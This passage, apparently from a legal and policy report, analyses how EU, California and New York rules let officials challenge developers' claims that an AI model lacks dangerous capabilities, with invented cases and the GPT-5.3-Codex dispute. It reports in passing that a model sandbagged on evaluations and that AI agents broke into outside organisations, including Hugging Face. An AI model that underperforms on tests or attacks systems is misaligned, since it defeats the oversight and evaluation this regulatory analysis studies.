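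| Mitigation (Article 93) | The Commission's evaluation | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level | Add safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | None specified | Necessary and appropriate | Limit or end the model's availability |
| Interim measure (implementing regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage | Prima facie (first-sight) finding of an infringement | Follow the order, for example by keeping the model off the market |
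| Fine (Article 101) | An infringement or a failure to cooperate | Intent or negligence | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page sets no fixed deadline for a provider's reply, so each request must state its own. A request is most useful for obtaining the detailed records that the provider leaves out of its Model Report. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation. An interview could establish why the testers stopped when they did.

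The Act mentions access to a model through programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, also lets the Commission request the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), the ability to inspect and change its internal state, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed and require the provider to switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. Formally, this is better access than the Code guarantees to external evaluators.

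Article 93, as published on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has no power to make it redo a weak evaluation. The Commission could still test the model itself and request safeguards, or fine the provider for infringing Article 55.

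Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Many disputes over findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability would probably end this way, because both sides avoid a long argument about test scores. The disadvantage is that the matter can close without anyone establishing whether the finding was wrong.

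The interim measure is the Commission's fastest power, but it may be the most vulnerable to a court challenge. It appears in the implementing regulation, but the Act allows that regulation to set out only the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A company barred from selling its model could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

### Three grounds of attack

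The simplest objection is that the Model Report is incomplete. An official can compare the report with the Code's list of contents and see that it lacks the random samples or the safety margin, without knowing anything about the model's true ability. If the company leaves something out again when it answers a formal request, the Commission can fine it for that omission alone.

An official might instead accept that the report is complete but object to the method. For example, the company may have tested its model with simple prompts when the Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. The documents alone can show this too, although judging what was state of the art at the time takes expertise. Because the Code is voluntary, a breach of it is not automatically a breach of the Act, so the Commission must also connect the fault to Article 55, which requires evaluations that reflect the state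 of the art.

The hardest way to contest a finding is to show that its conclusion is wrong. A bad method does not prove that the model has the capability, so the Commission usually needs its own evaluation or evidence from real use. Still, the Commission has the easier side of the argument, since it only has to get the model to do the task.

The Commission can fine a company for a wrong conclusion only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company can test carefully, report everything and still miss a capability that someone finds two months later with a new technique. Even then, the Commission can request safeguards or a recall, because Article 93 does not require fault.

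### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Future of Life Institute says they can expect "increased trust" from the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

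Signing can hurt a company in a dispute, though, because the Commission can use the company's own statements against it. A signatory has chosen a risk tier, explained why that tier matters and stated the conditions under which its finding would fail. A company that hasn't signed may have made none of these statements, so officials would first have to find out what it claims and how it reached that conclusion. Article 91 allows them to request this information, but that takes longer.

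### A disputed finding from alert to safeguards

The company from the earlier example released its model on 1 March 2027. The model had scored 41% on a test of 200 biology tasks, and the company's allowances raised that to 58%, below the 60% tier. Suppose that in April outside evaluators tell the scientific panel that a little further training makes the model much better at laboratory problems.

The panel sends a qualified alert on 3 May. On 17 May, the last day of its two-week window, the AI Office decides to act and asks the company for its complete test records by 7 June. The records show that the testers had tried further training. A partly trained version scored 47% before a software fault ended the run, and, with the launch approaching, nobody restarted it. The company left the run out of its Model Report.

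The Commission can now challenge the report as incomplete, because the company left out a relevant result, and challenge the method, because the company abandoned a standard way to draw out the model's ability. The 47% does not put the model above the tier, but using it in place of 41%, with the same allowances, would have brought the total to 64%, and the finding would have failed.

To test the conclusion itself, the Commission consults the AI Board and requests access to the model's weights by 12 July. Its experts spend four weeks training and testing the model, which then completes 123 of the 200 tasks, or 61.5%. The company objects that a 200-task test has a margin of error of almost 7 points, so the model's true score could be as low as 55%.

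That objection would not matter, because Article 93 requires only a serious and substantiated concern, not proof that the model is above the tier. The company's Framework explains why a model at 60% would need stronger safeguards, and the company was supposed to leave room for error and later gains. The company could still argue that exceeding its tier does not amount to a systemic risk across the EU, but this would be difficult because it told the AI Office that the tier kept the risk acceptable.

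Article 94 gives the provider procedural rights by applying a provision of the EU's product-safety rules (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). Under that provision, the Commission must state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If the Commission sends its proposed measures on 16 August, the provider has until 30 August. The Commission could then formally request stricter biology filters on 6 September, 27 weeks after the model went on sale.

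This timetable is optimistic because it allows no time for extensions, a dispute about the experts or technical problems with access. The company could shorten it by offering the filters in June.

### Fines and the courts

The Commission could also open proceedings to impose a fine, and the missing 47% result would be good evidence of negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover was €4 billion, the maximum would be €120 million. For a company with turnover below €500 million, it would be €15 million.

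The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The company can then see the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents on strict terms, so they could check how the Commission's testers reached the 61.5% figure.

The Commission generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. The period starts again with each request for information or other investigative step, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A weak finding could therefore still lead to a fine after the company has replaced the model.

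A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, normally within two months, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but since it can fine a provider that ignores a request, a court would probably treat the request as a binding decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

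When a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, the EU courts usually check the facts, the procedure and the reasoning, and look for manifest errors. They would probably not decide for themselves how well a model performs laboratory tasks. The Commission would therefore need to document its own test to the standard the Code sets for companies. The courts have wider powers over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

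Outsiders would find it much harder to bring a challenge. A biologist who believes the Commission wrongly accepted a finding may have no decision to challenge, and EU courts rarely hear cases brought by individuals whom a decision does not directly concern.

### The first requests

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes the AI Office's technical dialogues with companies as "a first tool of choice" and says the office reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Dialogue is quick, and companies may speak more openly. However, it leaves no public record, so the AI Office may already have disputed a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability without outsiders knowing.

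The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies.

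The Commission has sent questions on safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright to about 20 companies, according to its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered independent external evaluation, which is directly relevant to findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidelines on how such evaluations should work. If those guidelines are specific, they could settle some of what the Code leaves open by using the word "appropriate".

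The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient because, as Mondaq explains, companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so the requests appear to be binding whatever their title.

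In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had reportedly found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. If the formal replies are also insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the models under Article 92.

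The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, since it regulates models that a provider places on the EU market. The answer matters less for a finding that a model already on the market lacks a dangerous capability. Even if the attacking model was unreleased, the attack may be evidence of what a closely related commercial model can do, and the AI Office can ask about the commercial model.

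No evaluation under Article 92, request for measures under Article 93, interim measure or fine appears to have become public by December 2026.

### Who would do the testing

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If those 40 had to check each of the 10 or so companies that received safety questions for the Code's four compulsory risks, there would be about one person per risk for each company. Most of the companies have several models, and not all of the 40 will be testers. McNeil reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

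The Office's known support is clearest for cyber risks, where it can draw on a dedicated cybersecurity unit in its own department and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model. The staffing figures don't show how many people can test for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks. For those, the Office may have to rely on outside experts. It can appoint them directly from the scientific panel, choose them from a standing list or hire them through public procurement. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who supports model testing.

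The Commission could have difficulty finding outside experts who are both skilled and independent. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts that expert has had with a model provider during at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most relevant experience, work inside leading developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a company could object to an evaluator that also works for its competitor.

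Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes great expertise and enough time. Until August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it in July as relying on negotiated access to American models. The Commission can now demand access, but it still needs people with the expertise to use it.

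### Are the powers fast enough?

The Commission may be able to deter misleading reports without testing every model. Companies know that officials could later obtain their records, interview their staff and retrain their model, and that a misleading report could cost them 3% of their turnover. This gives them a good reason to keep honest records, even if the AI Office investigates only one finding a year.

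The threat is less effective against honest mistakes, because a company that believes its finding is correct has no reason to conceal anything. Only a test by someone else is likely to reveal the error, and in the example this happened more than five months after the model's release. Developers now replace their leading models so often that the Commission might finish testing one just as the developer releases its successor with a new finding.

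Officials' public comments could also affect how candid companies are. Virkkunen said in October that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. Even a reasonable-sounding remark like this may discourage companies from making a precautionary classification. The AI Office should want companies to admit when they cannot rule out a capability, because they may otherwise claim confidently that the capability is absent, and the office lacks the staff to check such claims.

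The Commission could gain time by requesting test results before a model is released. It can receive notice of a model before training begins, and Article 91 does not expressly require it to wait for the release. A provider might object that the Act does not yet apply to a model that is not on the market. If that objection failed, the Commission could examine the elicitation and the safety margin while the provider was still testing, when correcting a mistake would mean a few weeks' delay instead of a recall.

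## California's SB 53 and the ban on misleading risk statements

Under SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, large frontier developers choose their own capability thresholds, publish them and report how each new model compares. No official has to approve the result, but a developer that misleads people about it can face a penalty. SB 53 does not give California's officials the European Commission's power to demand access to a model and test a company's finding themselves.

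### How a developer assesses itself

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing its approach to ten subjects. One is how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using its models internally.

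The law does not set thresholds, name a test, require a standard of elicitation or mention a safety margin. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but a company that rarely uses them can apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passage.

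A company must comply with its own framework. If it promises in the framework to run a test with further training before each release, skipping that test breaks the law, even though the law doesn't require the test. This makes promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely.

A company can also change its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. For example, it could raise its biological threshold from 60% to 70% a week before releasing a model and not explain the change until three weeks after the release.

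| Document | Timing | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Review at least once a year; material changes published within 30 days | The public | How the developer defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third parties |
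| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | What happened and why it qualifies |

A system card can serve as the transparency report. Because the law requires only summaries, a company could report a score and a conclusion without explaining how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities. The company's framework determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

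The California law's internal-use summaries cover models that the EU's Code may not reach until they are close to release, which is a strength of the law. But the Office of Emergency Services has no express duty to review these summaries and no express power to demand the tests behind them.

Incident reports could give the office evidence that a finding was wrong, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's servers, showing an ability its developer had denied, and the developer might not have to report it.

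### What the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists "dangerous capability" as a separate defined term in the August 2025 version of SB 53. Late amendments folded that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). A developer's framework must still address capabilities, but the central legal term now concerns risk, and a model can have a dangerous capability without posing a catastrophic risk.

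The risk must be "foreseeable and material". Courts usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so a company probably couldn't defend itself by saying it never looked for the risk. "Material" is harder to apply because the law sets no probability threshold. Suppose a company estimates a one-in-100,000 chance each year that its model will help cause an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, which the company might call immaterial. An official could reply that the possible scale of the attack makes even a small chance material.

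The definition also concerns the risk from how the developer builds, stores, uses or releases the model, so the developer can take its safeguards into account. A statement that a model poses no catastrophic risk therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

To meet the law's test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model must provide "expert-level assistance". The law does not define the phrase, and test results can conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols but above the median expert's 22.1% on virology troubleshooting. A company could cite the protocol result to argue that such a model falls short of expert level, and a critic could cite the virology result to argue the opposite. OpenAI avoided this dispute by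 applying its stronger biological safeguards anyway.

The phrase may also exclude some help that matters. A model that answers a novice's 500 basic questions might shorten a weapons project by a year without giving any answer that only an expert could give. A company that tests only for expert answers would not detect this kind of help.

A cyberattack meets this part of the definition of catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that makes a skilled criminal ten times faster may fall outside it if the criminal directs the attack. A developer can therefore concede that its model is good at hacking but deny that it poses a catastrophic risk, on the grounds that the model cannot work alone.

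The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Suppose a process has 12 steps, 11 of which are in published papers, and the model supplies the twelfth and explains why the user's last attempt failed. The developer can't fairly call that output public information. To rely on the exclusion, it should compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, though the law doesn't require this.

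### Which statements are unlawful

The main way to contest a developer's finding under SB 53 is to argue that the developer misled people about it. The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks.

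The ban covers statements in general, including those in interviews and blog posts. It also covers misleading statements, so a literally true sentence can break the law if it leaves a materially false impression.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere claim can still be unlawful if it had no reasonable basis, so the ban can cover careless claims as well as lies. The developer would probably have to prove that the exception applies, since California courts generally place that burden on whoever relies on one.

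The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. Under the text, a company that skips a promised test because it misread its own framework cannot use good faith as a defence, although a court might reduce the penalty.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company's framework sets a biological threshold at 60 out of 100 laboratory tasks and promises stronger filters for any model that reaches it. The company releases a model with ordinary filters and says the model is below the threshold.

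In the case of an honest error, the company's staff test the model for six weeks with good tools and further training, and the model completes 41 tasks. Two months later, a university group publishes a new training technique that raises the score to 66. The original statement was wrong, but the company believed it and had used the best methods available, so the exception should protect the company.

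Once the company learns of the research, it is no longer reasonable for an executive to repeat the old claim in an interview. Leaving the old report online is less clearly a violation, because SB 53, unlike the EU Code, has no express duty to correct a report about an unchanged model. The company must still add the stronger filters if its framework promises them for any model that reaches 60.

In another version of this example, the company overstates its testing. Its staff spent three days giving plain prompts to the version that customers use, which completed 41 tasks and refused 30 others, but the transparency report describes "extensive testing with state-of-the-art elicitation". That description is itself misleading about how the company manages risk, so the Attorney General would not have to prove that the model could complete more than 41 tasks. The company would have trouble claiming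 good faith, since its staff knew how they had tested the model.

If the company had instead disclosed the three days, the plain prompts and the 30 refusals, it would not have misled anyone about the test, but the finding would be just as weak. SB 53 punishes the company for overstating its test but allows weak testing unless the framework promised something better. Vague praise is also safer for the company than a specific claim, because a court can more easily check whether testers used further training than whether their work was "rigorous".

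Finally, suppose the company reports that the standard version completed 41 tasks but conceals that a version with further training completed 68. The first number is true, but reporting it alone is misleading. The company can't call the omission a redaction, because SB 53 allows redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and the company must describe and justify them as far as those reasons permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

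Leaving out the 68 probably also breaks the company's duty to summarise its assessment results, and releasing the model without stronger filters breaks the company's own framework. This is the easiest of the three cases to win, if someone tells the state about the 68.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Late amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. If a court counted three violations in the case of the concealed result, the company would owe at most $3 million. For a company with $4 billion in revenue, that is less than 0.1% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

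SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue is subject to the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no penalty if that developer breaks it.

The clause also does not mention orders to retest a model, add safeguards or stop selling it. In a case brought under SB 53 alone, a court could therefore rule that a finding was misleading, and the model could still stay on the market unchanged.

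Employees are the most likely source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the people who test for dangerous capabilities. A tester with reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority. The tester in the invented case would need reasonable cause to believe that the report was unlawful, but would not need to show that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe.

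A company may not punish an employee for making such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

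These protections cover an employee's disclosures to officials and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to an outside evaluator. An embedded evaluator who discovers the concealed 68 is not the developer's employee, so has to rely on whatever the contract allows.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect, and it depended partly on a finding that the model lacked a certain capability. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with the release.

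OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cyber capability, a level in its framework that requires extra safeguards. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. According to the Midas Project, the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

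OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the company had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

The parties therefore disagreed first about how to read the framework, and then about the model. The model's autonomy was irrelevant under the Midas Project's reading, but under OpenAI's reading, the company's defence depended on the finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

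The evidence for that finding was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed with the finding.

Other results in the same document suggest caution. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about biology or chemistry, and warned that the model's improvement at simulated sabotage might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on inability.

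The evidence does not support a confident finding that OpenAI was right or wrong. Apollo used short tasks and explicitly told the model to carry out sabotage. The security firm Irregular also tested the model on multi-stage cyber scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none of them.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, but uncertainty about its autonomy as a reason not to require them. The company also argued that monitoring of the model's internal use suggested it had little tendency to misbehave. But it conceded that this monitoring worked after the fact and would not have been an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use, which made the finding about autonomy more important.

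An allegation that OpenAI had misled the public about the model's autonomy would probably have failed. The company wrote that it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy, which is weaker than saying the model had none, and it disclosed that its tests were only proxies. The better allegation was that OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework, for which there is no good-faith exception.

That would have required a court to interpret the framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The Midas Project's argument is strong even if the wording was unclear. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a developer that writes its own safety rules should not benefit from writing them badly.

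The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over the release appears to have become public by December 2026.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California did sue OpenAI later in the year, over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

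The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies, which is similar to conduct that SB 53 prohibits. The state argues that OpenAI knew how dangerous its models were, and does not accuse the company of wrongly denying that they were capable.

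The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Under the unfair competition law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. Courts can also order a company to change its conduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants such an order and also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

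The case also shows how difficult it can be to get evidence. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on OpenAI by the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the inquiry as covering cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An official trying to reconstruct how a company tested for one capability could face the same problem.

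Private groups are trying the unfair competition law too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other organisations, seeks a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalty, but they might try to use a breach of SB 53 as the basis for a court order, because the unfair competition law bans unlawful business practices and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. They would have to show that they had lost money or property, which would be difficult for a biologist who simply thinks a finding is wrong.

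### Can the state enforce more than the worst cases?

Critics of the false-statement rule can argue that it will catch only egregious conduct. The developer writes the threshold, chooses the test and publishes a summary, and the good-faith exception protects most honest judgments. To win, the state must show that the company's statement clearly contradicted what it knew. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53 as a low bar: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

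This criticism is slightly too pessimistic about the law's text. A company can violate the ban without lying if it claims too much for a careless test, and it can violate the law by failing to follow its framework even if it makes no false statement. The criticism is more convincing about practice, because if a company keeps its framework vague and its summaries short, an official may have no statement specific enough to disprove. Requiring every transparency report to include the elicitation method and the safety margin would help more than a larger penalty, because companies would then have to make claims that others could check.

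A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban may also lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk altogether, since any statement might later count as misleading.

SB 53 limits this effect, because large developers cannot release a new frontier model without publishing something about their assessments, and the exception protects reasonable statements that turn out to be wrong. Disclosure may also help a company. For example, OpenAI's admission about its proxy tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card would have been useful evidence of good faith. The worry is stronger for voluntary statements, such as an executive's estimate of risk in an interview, where silence is lawful and has no downside. The private lawsuit against the five developers gives companies another reason to stay silent, because the plaintiffs use warnings about AI from the developers'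 leaders against them.

If a company's tests find no sign of a dangerous ability, the ban is more likely to make the company word that result cautiously than leave it out. The company might write "the model did not show this ability in our tests", which is much harder to prove false than "the model lacks this ability". The weaker claim is often more accurate, so this would be an improvement, as long as the company does not choose its safeguards as if it had established the stronger one.

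### Federal preemption and the FTC

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Confidentiality terms in a federal testing contract might therefore limit what a developer has to publish.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions President Trump's 2025 executive order against state AI safety laws, but the order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override SB 53, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, and neither appears to have happened by December 2026. The California Attorney General's Office says Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI.

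OpenAI presents the state laws as a step towards federal rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states align on safeguards while the federal government builds a national standard. How much of SB 53 would survive depends on the wording of that standard. The original form of the FRONTIER Act bars new state duties on risk transparency. If Congress passed that version, a developer could argue that the false-statement rule is such a duty, and California could answer that a ban on deception is different from a duty to disclose. General laws against deceptive business practices would be more likely to survive.

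The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended to deceive. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. It is unclear whether the investigation covers claims about what their models cannot do. If it does, the FTC could challenge a misleading inability finding even if Congress displaced SB 53.

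## New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York enacted a stricter law than California's SB 53, then replaced it within months. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have decided whether a developer had good grounds for concluding that its model lacked a dangerous capability. The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows SB 53.

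According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), Hochul reportedly signed the bill as passed because lawmakers had agreed to adopt her changes in January.

### The ban and the test records

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Deployment included the developer's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate models.

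Developers also had to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards.

The bill did not require developers to publish their test records or send them to anyone. The Attorney General could demand a developer's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them, but would have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get the test records. The bill also did not provide access to the model, which is needed to repeat a test.

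The protocol had to describe in detail how the company tested whether people could increase the risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. This came close to requiring elicitation, because a company that tested only with plain prompts would have had no procedure to describe for a modified model.

### How a court could have judged a finding

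In a suit under the ban, the Attorney General would have had to prove that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk. The company would have relied on its inability finding, and the court would have had to decide how much weight to give it, probably after hearing experts from both sides. The ban had no good-faith exception, so a company could not have won just by showing it sincerely believed its model was safe.

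The bill did not define "unreasonable". A court might have borrowed a method from negligence law that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *q* be the chance that the finding is wrong, *p* the yearly chance of an attack if it is wrong, and *L* the loss from an attack. The expected loss per year is

*q* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose *p* is one in 1,000, *L* is $10 billion, and stronger filters would prevent the attack for $1 million a year. If a weak test leaves a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, the expected loss is $3 million, so releasing the model without the filters looks unreasonable. If careful testing reduces that chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to $300,000 and the company can defend its decision.

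No court would have had such exact numbers, but the calculation shows how weak testing could count against a developer even without proof that the model was dangerous. The developer could have replied that a model without the ability creates no risk, however poor the testing. The bill did not specify whether a court should judge the risk by the model's actual ability or by what a careful developer would have known at the time.

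A developer accused over biological misuse had a better defence. If another person inflicted the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An attack with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening is hardly probable, so the ban was weaker than it looked for biological misuse, where a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability matters most.

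### What replaced the ban

The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the ban with a requirement to publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments, as in California. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its rule against misleading statements are also nearly the same as California's.

The amendment removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests. As in California, a company must keep for five years whatever it redacts from a published document, but the act does not require it to keep records of tests that it never planned to publish.

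The amendment also narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. The original version covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version adopts California's definition.

Some changes made the law stricter. The original act banned false or misleading statements only if a developer made them knowingly, in or about documents the act required. The amended act bans them whether they are knowing or careless, wherever the developer makes them. A New York framework must also describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company approaches it. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a vague framework does not comply.

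The original ban may briefly have been in effect. The signed bill was due to take effect on the 90th day after signing, which Alston & Bird gives as 19 March 2026. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it. Nobody appears to have enforced the ban in that time.

### What New York adds to California's rules

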